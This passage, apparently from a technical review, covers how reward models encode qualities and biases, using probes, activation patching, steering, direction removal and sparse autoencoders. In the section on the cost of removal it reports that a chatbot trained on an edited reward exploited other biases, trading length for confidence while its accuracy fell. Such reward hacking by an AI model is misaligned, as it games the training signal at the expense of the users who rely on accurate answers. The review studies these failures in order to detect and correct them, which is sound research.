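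Two other AI models each scored the same 20,000 responses from 1 to 5 on every quality, using a fixed rubric of 25 criteria. The probes learned to predict the average of the two scores from 18,800 of these responses, and the other 1,200 were used for validation. The probes take their input from six layers, using both the last token and the average over the response, which gives 30,720 coordinates for the smaller model and 49,152 for the larger one. A logistic function then maps each output to the range from 1 to 5.

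The table shows average percentage scores on four benchmarks of response ranking.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head trained on comparisons | 61.25 | 62.46 |
| Five probes, no comparison training | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| One probe for the average of the five labels | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Five probes after comparison training | 66.02 | 68.06 |

The five probes beat the scalar head by about five points, but separating the qualities accounts for only a small part of that gain. A single probe trained on the average label comes within 0.2 points of the five probes in the smaller model and 1.1 points in the larger one. The extra layers also add little, since five probes on the last layer alone score 65.18 and 67.88. The ratings from the other AI models probably account for most of the improvement. Comparison training adds only 1.3 and 2.1 points, and the probes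 beat the scalar head even without it. This fits the earlier finding that probes on pretrained models predict preferences nearly as well as probes on optimised ones.

To test whether the five probes measure different things, Wang, Wu and colleagues took 200 good responses and had an AI model damage each one in five ways, once for each quality. People checked and corrected the edits. The table shows how far the average scores fell in the 4-billion-parameter model.

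| Edit | Accuracy | Compliance | Clarity | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Less compliant | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Less clear | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Less complete | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Less faithful to context | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In every row, the largest drop is in the score for the quality that the edit damaged, which the researchers take as evidence that the probes are specific. But the clarity edits cause the largest drop in all five columns, and they lower the accuracy score four times as much as the accuracy edits do. The clarity edits may have been more severe than the others, but someone still couldn't conclude from a low accuracy score that a response contained errors.

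The researchers found better evidence that the probes differ by subtracting, for each quality, the part of the probe's score that the other four scores could predict. They did the same for the labels. The residual scores still correlated with the matching residual labels at 0.59 to 0.79, so the hidden states contain some linearly decodable information about each quality beyond how good the response is overall.

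### ArmoRM and its 19 scores

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, an earlier reward model built in a similar way. The researchers froze a reward model trained on comparisons and fitted 19 linear outputs to its last hidden state by ordinary linear regression. The labels came from eight datasets and included ratings by people and by GPT-4. The outputs cover qualities such as correctness, honesty, safety and the readability of code. Some are near-duplicates, since the researchers kept helpfulness scores from two datasets separate because the judges and guidelines differed.

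A small network called the gate reads the prompt and gives each output a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Most of the outputs were strongly correlated with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to make that correlation zero on a reference dataset. If w_i is the vector for output i, λ_i that multiple and g_i(x) the gate's weight for prompt x, the vector that scores responses to that prompt is

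w(x) = Σ g_i(x) (w_i − λ_i w_verbosity)

The reward is therefore still linear in the response's hidden state for any one prompt, but the reward direction changes from prompt to prompt. This may be why Nadaf found that the depth at which the gap between chosen and rejected responses forms varies much more in ArmoRM than in the Skywork model.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from, and its reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 97.3. The hidden states hadn't changed, so they must have contained information about good reasoning that the original head used poorly. As with the five-probe model, the additional labels account for some of the improvement.

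In ArmoRM's documentation, Wang, Xiong and colleagues identify its frozen network as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, which Huo and colleagues tested on MRMBench as a separate model. The two models' hidden states are therefore identical, and probes on them should get identical scores. They do on the hard version, but on the easy version the helpfulness scores are 67.5% and 66.0%. A 1.5-point gap between two reward models on MRMBench may therefore not reflect a real difference between them.

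### A probe that cannot fail

An informal audit of ArmoRM, posted online in 2026, tested with probes whether the model's 19 outputs represent anything real. For each output, it labelled 1,600 responses as above or below the median score, then trained a linear classifier to predict that label from the last hidden state. The accuracies ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, and the audit concluded that every output was strongly encoded.

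This test was bound to succeed, just as a probe for a reward model's own preferences only recovers w. Each output is a linear function of the hidden state, so a linear classifier with the same weights and a suitable threshold is always right, even if the weights are random and the output is labelled "honesty". The audit's probes probably fell short of 100% because the audit first compressed the 4,096 coordinates to 50, which kept about 80% of the variance, and had a limited number of responses to train on. The accuracies don't show whether an output measures the quality in its name, because testing that requires labels from outside the model.

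The correlations between the outputs are more informative, because nothing in the design forces them. Across the same responses, the average absolute correlation between two outputs was 0.45. Of the 171 pairs, 25 had a correlation above 0.7, and the audit sorted the 19 outputs into about five groups. Its results for particular outputs need caution, since four of the names it used, including "engagement" and "depth", don't belong to any ArmoRM output. The overall amount of correlation doesn't depend on the names. Some of it is unsurprising given the near-duplicates, but 19 scores that behave like about five explain a reward in much less detail than they seem to.

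The weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, and their overlap accounted for only 28% of the variation in the correlations between outputs. Outputs can be correlated even when their weight vectors are perpendicular, because the covariance between two outputs is w_iᵀ Σ w_j, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. This depends on how the states vary as well as on the angle between the vectors. For example, if two coordinates of the hidden state have a correlation of 0.9, and one output uses only the first while the other uses only the second, the weight vectors are perpendicular but the outputs still have a correlation of 0.9.

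### Why correlated qualities get overlapping directions

Concept directions can overlap even when the network represents two qualities separately, because good responses tend to be good in several ways at once. Suppose correctness adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and helpfulness adds (0, 1). Half the responses are correct, and 90% of the correct ones are helpful, compared with 10% of the wrong ones. The correct responses then average (1, 0.9) and the wrong ones (0, 0.1), so the difference of means for correctness is (1, 0.8). The same calculation gives (0.8, 1) for helpfulness. The cosine between these two directions is 0.98, although the qualities themselves move the hidden state in perpendicular directions.

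This may partly explain why Nadaf's six concept directions seem to share a component, if the examples for one quality also differed in another.

A linear probe can do better than a difference of means. In this example, a least-squares probe for correctness would put all its weight on the first coordinate, which alone predicts the label perfectly. But real hidden states are noisy. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate, the least-squares probe for correctness points along (1, 0.59) and the one for helpfulness along (0.59, 1), with a cosine of 0.87. Each probe now puts some weight on the other quality's coordinate because this improves the prediction. If correct responses were always helpful and wrong ones never were, no method could separate the two qualities from these data.

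The label definitions add to the overlap. In HelpSteer, a response gets full marks for correctness only if it is accurate and leaves out no necessary details, and completeness is also part of being helpful.

The remedy is to collect responses in which the qualities are uncorrelated. If equal shares of the correct and wrong responses were helpful, the difference of means for correctness would be exactly (1, 0). The ArmoRM audit took a similar approach with HelpSteer2, a later version of HelpSteer, choosing pairs that differed by at least two points in one quality and at most one point in each of the others. Its results suggest that ArmoRM measures verbosity far more reliably than helpfulness. The verbosity output scored the more verbose response higher in 95% of the pairs chosen for verbosity, while the helpfulness output scored the more helpful one higher in only 67% of the pairs chosen for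 helpfulness.

### What a probe result needs

Several controls could test whether a probe decodes the intended quality, but showing that the reward depends on that quality requires intervening on the hidden state.

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it again. The new score shows what an uninformative probe would get, including any advantage from one class being more common. This control would have made the problem in MRMBench obvious. Testing on new responses matters because the probes in *Multi-Head ProbeRM* have more coordinates than training examples and could probably fit even random labels on the training data.

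A second control is to fit the probe to a network that has not had the training in question. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, used this control with language models that read descriptions of engineering sketches. One set of probes predicted whether a sketch had too few, too many or the right number of geometric constraints. These probes scored 0.72 to 0.74, where chance is 0.33. Probes fitted to networks with random weights scored 0.68 to 0.69, so nearly all of the improvement over chance was available without training the network.

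On a different task, identifying how two parts of a sketch were related, using random weights lowered the score by 0.17 to 0.22, and shuffling the labels lowered it to about chance. These results gave Liang and colleagues good evidence that pretraining had made the information easier to decode. For reward models, the original language model can serve as the baseline instead of random weights.

Length and formatting need a separate control, since long answers tend to look both complex and helpful. A researcher can fit a probe to these surface features alone and see how much the hidden state adds, or compare responses of similar length. The training and test data should also share no prompts. Otherwise a probe can learn which questions tend to get correct responses instead of learning to detect correctness.

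The last control is to test the probe on a new domain. The truth probes that worked on ordinary statements barely beat chance on sycophantic lies. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that linear probes for simple reward-model biases, fitted to synthetic data, still work on out-of-distribution data.

The table shows which controls the main studies reported.

| Control | MRMBench | Multi-Head ProbeRM | ArmoRM | ArmoRM audit |
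|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | No | No | No | No |
| Model without comparison training | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Length and surface features | No | Partly: balanced lengths in training, varied styles in one benchmark | Partly: verbosity penalty | For the outputs, not the probes |
| No shared prompts | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Labels from outside the model | Yes | Yes, from other AI models | Yes, from people and GPT-4 | Not for the probes |
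| New domains | No | For ranking, not for each quality | For ranking, not for each quality | For the outputs, not the probes |

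## Whether the reward depends on the directions that are found

A probe can find a quality in the hidden state even when that quality has no effect on the reward. To learn what the reward depends on, researchers can split the reward into contributions from different parts of the network, or change the hidden state and measure how the reward changes. Just before the reward head, these two approaches are nearly the same calculation, so some experiments are less informative than they look.

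### Splitting the reward by layer

Reward models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two components: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to the vector it receives. The final hidden state is therefore a sum,

h = e + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ)

where e is the last token's starting vector and the sum runs over all layers ℓ. Taking the dot product with w splits the reward in the same way:

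r = w·e + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b

A model with 32 layers has 64 of these components. A component's attribution for a preference pair is its contribution to the chosen response's reward minus its contribution to the rejected response's reward. The split is exact except for the final normalisation, which rescales each response by a somewhat different amount.

Nadaf computed attributions for about 695 RewardBench pairs in each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In both models, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 96% of pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, roughly the same ten components contributed most for all three qualities. The average overlap between the qualities' lists of top components was 0.88, where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 in ArmoRM. Skywork therefore doesn't seem to have separate late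 components for correctness and safety, although one component could still write the two qualities along different directions.

Adding up the contributions layer by layer shows where the gap between chosen and rejected responses forms. In Skywork, the gap reaches half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it reached that point at an average depth of between 64% and 78% for each of the four qualities tested. For ArmoRM, Nadaf used the average of the 19 output vectors and ignored the gate.

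Even when the gap appears late, the earlier layers may already hold information about the preference along other directions, which the later layers then turn towards w. This would fit Galatolo and Beloucif's finding that probe accuracy can peak around the middle of a language model.

### Activation patching

Attribution describes how the network reached a score, while activation patching tests what would happen if one component behaved differently. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves the output of one component. They then run it on the second sentence, replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carried the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

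Researchers can run a reward model on the chosen response from a preference pair, replace one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and measure how far the reward falls. This tests whether the component is necessary for the high reward. The reverse swap, which puts the component's output on the chosen response into a run on the rejected one, tests whether it is sufficient.

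*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that patching can create hidden states the network never normally produces and can change several correlated variables at once. If several parts of the network do the same job, patching one of them may have little effect even though the network uses it.

Nadaf patched all 64 components and checked whether those with large attributions also had large patching effects. The table gives the rank correlations.

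| Quality of the pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the final MLP had the largest attribution, 5.60, but almost no patching effect. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31, but an unremarkable attribution. Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance. He suggests that parallel paths compensate for the loss of a late MLP, but nothing can compensate for damage to the early layers.

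Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, so the table is weak evidence of how large the disagreement usually is. There is also a problem with the explanation, because only the normalisation and the head come after the final MLP, and no other component can compensate for a change in its output. If we replace its output at the last token with its output for the rejected response, the reward must change by about the amount that attribution assigned, apart from the effect of rescaling. A large attribution is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect near zero.

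The likely cause is how the library aligns two responses of different lengths. It copies the saved output token by token, up to the length of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the chosen response keeps its own activity. The final MLP's output at earlier tokens never reaches the head, so patching it doesn't change the reward. If the rejected response is longer, the last token of the chosen response receives activity from a token partway through the rejected one.

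In the early layers, the same procedure gives the rest of the network a mixture of two unrelated responses. Replacing the whole response would change the reward by the gap between the two responses' rewards, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. The first MLP's effect was nearly five times that average, which suggests that the patched network was processing something like garbled text. Pairs of equal length that differ in only a few words would be a much better test. Attribution could still be misleading for the early and middle layers, because later layers process their output, but these three pairs don't show how often it is.

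### Adding a concept direction just before the head

Nadaf's experiment with six concept directions, mentioned earlier, tests this more directly. He scaled each direction to length 1, added between −2 and 2 times this vector to the last token's hidden state, and measured the reward. The slope is the change in reward per unit added. These are the results for Skywork.

| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
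|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The rewards fell on almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, at least locally. But the result depends on where he added the vector. The library uses the last layer by default, and only the final normalisation lies between that layer and the head.

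Adding a vector v just before a linear head with weights w changes the reward by w·v. Plotting the reward against the amount of a unit vector added must therefore give a straight line, with a slope proportional to the vector's cosine with w. The normalisation multiplies this slope by a factor that stays nearly constant as long as the added vector is short compared with the hidden state. This applies to any vector, so a random direction with a typical cosine of 0.016 should give an equally straight line with a slope of about 0.05.

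The straight lines therefore confirm that the head is linear, which we already knew. They don't show that more confident responses move the hidden state along the confidence direction. The cosines also add little, because we could find out whether a direction raises the reward by scoring the texts. Each direction is an average difference between hidden states, so its dot product with w is, up to rescaling, the average difference in reward between the two sets of examples.

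Other results from the same library show how much depends on those texts. Skywork gave lower scores to confident versions and to longer versions of the same content, although its confidence and verbosity directions both raise the reward. These comparisons used only two or three pairs each, so they may be unrepresentative. But if the examples in both tests had differed only in confidence, the results should have had the same sign, so at least one set probably differed in something else as well.

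In ArmoRM, the ratio of slope to cosine varied from about 0.05 to 0.10. The two needn't be proportional in this model, because the average output vector isn't the one that produces the reward.

A stricter version of this test would add the vector at a middle layer, where the remaining layers could amplify it, transform it or make no use of it. It would also compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length, and check that the added amount matches the difference between real responses.

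### Removing a bias direction

Instead of adding a direction, researchers can remove one. *One Bias After Another* does this for biases in five reward models. Four are recent models based on Llama or Qwen, and the fifth is an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model. The method finds a bias direction p by difference of means at the last layer, scales it to length 1, and subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

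h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α to 1 removes that part entirely. With a linear head, the new reward is

r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h)

Removing p from the hidden states gives the same scores as replacing w with w − (w·p)p. So the reward must change unless p is perpendicular to w or to every hidden state. The experiment can still test whether one direction encodes the bias without also encoding the model's estimate of quality.

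To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct answers 171 and the verbose correct answers 477. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The table shows how often each model did so before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

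| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Removing the length direction reduced the old model's accuracy on verbose answers to chance, so its apparent skill with them came entirely from length. The newer models have the opposite bias, perhaps because their developers tried to stop them from rewarding verbosity. Removing the direction nearly closed the gap in Skywork-Qwen-8B but hardly helped Skywork-Llama-8B.

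The length direction also mattered less when the models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems. Removing it brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero in all five models. The average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

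### What remains after the hedging penalty

The uncertainty direction came from pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an expression of uncertainty. All five models penalised this wording, even when the hedged answer was right. On average, their accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. After the direction was removed, the average penalty in each model was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

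Removing the direction also revealed that the model's preference for direct answers depended on whether it ranked the correct answer highest, which the general penalty had hidden. On PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 98.8% of cases where it ranked the correct answer highest and in 87.2% of cases where it didn't. Afterwards, these figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics problems, at 59.9% and 50.8%.

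This resembles the earlier example in which people reward confidence in right answers and penalise it in wrong ones. The removal works because hedging moves the hidden state partly in a shared direction. But hedging must also change the state in ways that depend on the answer, or the model would score the two versions equally after the removal. So the reward depends both on the shared direction and on how hedging interacts with apparent correctness.

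Removal can also take away useful information. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether a model's reward for high confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component left the second model's correlation unchanged.

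Position bias, a preference for answers at a particular place in a list, responded less consistently. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

### The cost of removal

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed the length, position and uncertainty directions together. They counted each intervention as harmless if a statistical test could rule out a loss of five points. This margin is generous, since about five points separate the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard. But the measured losses were mostly small, and the largest for any of the four newer models was 1.9 points.

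Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so removal can change the size of the rewards much more than it changes accuracy. In one of the Skywork models, the average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected responses shrank from 20.2 to 5.0. This matters for RLHF, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that shrinking all rewards by some factor has the same effect as increasing that penalty by the same factor. A chatbot trained with the edited reward model may therefore learn much less from the rewards unless developers rescale them.

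Lamparth and colleagues also found that a chatbot can replace one bias with another. They trained a small Llama chatbot on a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the score for every token the chatbot wrote. Its responses became shorter and more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed the same. The experiment changed the score rather than a hidden state, but removing a direction could have a similar effect. Length and confidence can both be signs of a good answer, so a chatbot that can no longer raise its score through one may exploit the other.

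Tests on a fixed set of responses can't show whether editing a reward removed a bias or replaced it with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that both outcomes can produce identical results on such a set, even if the researchers know the true quality of every response. They recommend using the edited reward to train a model or select responses, and then measuring several biases. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

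### Biases that resist removal

*One Bias After Another* classifies two biases as too complex for a simple linear correction: sycophancy, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user, and sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. We would expect the second from the density-ratio argument.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question. The reward models accepted wrong suggestions 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. The researchers then removed the direction separating answers that agree with the user from answers that don't. On BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, this lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also lowered the model's rate of accepting correct suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0%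 to 16.8%.

This looks more like a successful linear removal than a failed one. The model became less likely to agree with anyone, so the reward must have depended on agreement along the removed direction. But that direction contributed to both harmful and helpful agreement. To keep only the helpful kind, the reward model would have to defer to users only when its certainty was low. That requires an interaction between agreement and certainty, which subtracting one direction can't create. Not all the results fit this pattern. On the mathematics problems, removal made AllenAI-Llama-8B accept more wrong suggestions, up from 75.6% to 88.7%.

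As a separate check, the researchers used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of response, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier on what was left. If one direction holds all the linearly decodable information, the second classifier should do no better than chance. The table gives the range of scores across the five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

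| What the classifier separates | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer positions | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Writing styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

*One Bias After Another* cites the table as support for its division into simple and complex biases, but the evidence is mixed. For style, scores for four of the five models dropped to about 0.54 after one direction was removed, so most of what a linear classifier could find about style lay along a single direction, as it did for position. Before any removal, scores were lower for style than for length, possibly because the rest of the information is nonlinear or because the labels are noisy. The paper reports no attempt to remove the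 style direction from the reward.

The sycophancy row compares agreeing with a wrong user to agreeing with a right one, so it doesn't test the direction between agreement and disagreement that the removal experiment used. The low scores suggest that the network represents the two kinds of agreement similarly, as we'd expect if agreement has the same direction in both.

A bias can also survive removal because it has several directions. In the earlier three-dimensional example, correctness moved the hidden state by (2, 1, 0) on the history question and by (−1, 2, 0) on the coding question. Removing the history direction changes the effective reward head from (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (−0.2, 0.4, 0). The correct history answers then score 0, the same as the wrong ones, but the correct coding answers still score 1. Removing the coding direction as well would eliminate this remaining difference, and nothing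 in the example is nonlinear. It would be better evidence of nonlinearity if a nonlinear probe still detected the bias after repeated removals had left linear classifiers at chance.

### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods start with a quality that a researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the hidden states themselves. It approximates each state as

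h ≈ Σ f_i d_i + c

where d_i is a direction in the dictionary, f_i is how strongly the corresponding feature is active, and c is a constant vector. Only a few of the f_i are nonzero for any one state. Taking the dot product with w gives

r ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·c + b

The number w·d_i, the feature's alignment with the reward, is the change in reward when the feature's activity rises by one unit. Researchers can calculate it without running the model again. The formula applies at the last layer, and only approximately, because the reconstruction is imperfect. At an earlier layer, later layers still process the feature, so researchers must remove it and rerun the model to measure its effect. Nadaf's library can calculate these alignments, but his paper reports no results from a sparse autoencoder.

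In an early experiment, posted on an online forum in 2024, the experimenter trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, which had been trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless chat data. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features, too many to remove one by one, so the experimenter estimated their effects with gradients and then checked the top 300 by removing them. One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the reward for web addresses and repeated text. Polite exchanges such as "Thank you. No problem!" and admitting to a mistake raised it.

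The experimenter then wrote new responses to test these interpretations. Adding the polite phrases to a plain answer about the capital of France raised the reward. But removing the related features usually accounted for only part of the difference, so something else also affected the reward.

### Editing features in the early layers

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) conducted a more systematic study, *SteerRM*, which used sparse autoencoders to reduce a bias towards formatted text. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) and one without. From the first ten layers, they chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They set these features to zero in six Llama-based reward models and passed the reconstructed states on to the later layers.

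Editing the features raised accuracy by 7.3 points on average on pairs where the wrong answer had better formatting. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer had better formatting, and by only 1.0 point where both had the same formatting. The reward models therefore depended on these features but could still judge content without them. The method also worked for a small politeness bias. Adding polite phrases to rejected responses lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and editing the features raised it to 66.0%.

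Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. One responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. Features found in Skywork also worked in the other five models, so the models share a representation of formatting, but the reward depended on it more in some models than in others. Removing these features from a reward model called Tulu reduced its accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% on pairs where the correct answer was better formatted.

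Sun, Yu and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain states, without a sparse autoencoder. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. They conclude that the average difference mixes formatting with quality, and that the features must be separated. But in Skywork, accuracy rose to 81.5% when the wrong answer had better formatting and fell to 20.8% when the correct one did, so the model had mostly switched to scoring plain text higher.

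One likely reason is that the researchers subtracted the full difference at every layer they edited. Each layer passes its vector on to the next, so subtracting the difference once reduces it in later layers too, and subtracting it again overshoots. They also subtracted it from plain responses, which had no formatting to remove. The projection in *One Bias After Another* avoids both problems because it subtracts only what is present. It lowered accuracy by less than a point on average. The two studies used different biases and layers, so we can't tell from them whether projection would have worked as well as the sparse autoencoder here.

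### A reward made of sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can also become part of the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to look for safety-related features in a reward model that is already trained. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, go further with a design called SARM. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, discard all the later layers, and compute the reward directly from the features:

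r = Σ z_i w_i

Here z_i is the activity of feature i and w_i is its weight. The autoencoder stays fixed while the weights and the earlier layers are trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. After training, GPT-4o describes each feature based on text that activates it. A feature it associated with calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight.

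The reward depends on these features by design. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant and found that rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety questions but hardly changed for other responses. The rise follows from the formula, but the experiment also showed that the feature was mostly inactive elsewhere, so a developer can adjust its weight without affecting much else.

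The design doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an older Skywork model nearly twice its size. A version with a randomly initialised layer in place of the autoencoder scored 68.4%, so the learned features helped. The two smaller versions scored 62.5% and 64.2%. The newer Skywork-Llama-8B scored higher than all of these, at about 89%.

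### Are the features superficial?

A common objection to the 2024 experiment was that its features look shallow. A penalty for every web address doesn't seem like a human preference, and reading a model's highest-scoring responses is enough to discover that it rewards the words "thank you".

The experimenter and others replied that the reward model was old and weak, and that its training data were inconsistent. Phrases such as "I don't know" and web addresses were associated with people's choices in that dataset, so the model may have learned an accurate but crude rule. The experiment also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward, where crude rules may matter most. Some test responses were unlike anything a chatbot would normally write. Other features, such as whether a response stayed on topic, did seem related to helpfulness. Researchers can also use features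 to find possible explanations that they would miss by simply reading high-scoring responses, and to test those explanations separately.

These replies are reasonable, but later studies don't settle the question. SteerRM found formatting features because its pairs differed only in formatting, so its results don't show how superficial the rest of the reward is. SARM's features sound more substantial, but their descriptions may overstate what they represent. The examples for its "ethical considerations" feature include a stock closing line that invites further questions, and the examples for its "derogatory and offensive" feature include advice to live frugally and change address often.

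Nadaf suggests a more direct measurement, which is to rank the features by their alignment with w and count how many are needed to account for most of the variation in reward on new responses. If researchers also checked what those features respond to, they could estimate how much of the reward comes from phrases and formatting. He lists this experiment as high priority but has not run it.

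## How pooling annotators who disagree changes what is learned

A quality's direction can be perpendicular to w even when every annotator cares about the quality, if some want more of it and others want less. Developers usually train a reward model on pooled preferences, meaning the share of all annotators who prefer one response to another, with no record of who chose what. The model then has to fit a mixture of the annotators' preferences.

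### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose two equally large groups of annotators disagree about bullet points. Adding them raises a response's reward by 2 for the first group and lowers it by 2 for the second, so annotators prefer the bulleted version with probability 0.88 in the first group and 0.12 in the second. The pooled probability is 0.5, which means the log-odds are zero, so the best-fitting reward head gives bullet points no weight.

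The hidden state may still encode bullet points. Once the model predicts 0.5, the gradients from the two groups cancel along w, and the loss doesn't directly act on the other directions. As with spelling in the earlier example, a probe could detect bullet points perfectly in a model that neither rewards nor penalises them. The reward would be the same if no annotator cared about bullet points.

Suppose 70% of annotators value bullet points at +2 and the other 30% at −2. The pooled probability of choosing the version with bullet points is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.65, which gives log-odds of 0.63. If both groups felt twice as strongly, at +4 and −4, the average value would double from 0.8 to 1.6, but the pooled log-odds would rise only to 0.81. The log-odds can never exceed log(7/3) = 0.85, because the 30% who dislike bullet points mostly choose the other version. The reward therefore depends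 mostly on how many people like bullet points and very little on how strongly they feel.

Pooling also breaks constant odds, even when every individual satisfies it. Suppose the same two groups also weight emoji at +2 and −2, respectively. For each person, adding both features changes the log-odds by the sum of the two effects. In the pooled data, adding either feature changes the log-odds by 0.63, but adding both changes them by 0.81 instead of 1.26. This violates the cycle condition, so no scalar reward can reproduce the pooled preferences. If annotators compare all four versions equally often, the best-fitting scalar reward gives each feature a weight of 0.53, which underestimates the preference for one added feature and overestimates the preference for two.

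Disagreement is common in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers read, verbosity contributed to 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%.

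There is also some evidence that people often see the same qualities but weigh them differently, as the two groups do. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people judged 21 disputed pairs. They agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time, but on individual attributes of the responses 92.8% of the time. The sample is small, and a high average can hide disagreement about the attributes that matter most. When AI judges in the same work picked different winners, they agreed only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct.

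### Why pooled training ranks by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They proved that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred to the others. The name comes from a voting rule that produces the same ranking.

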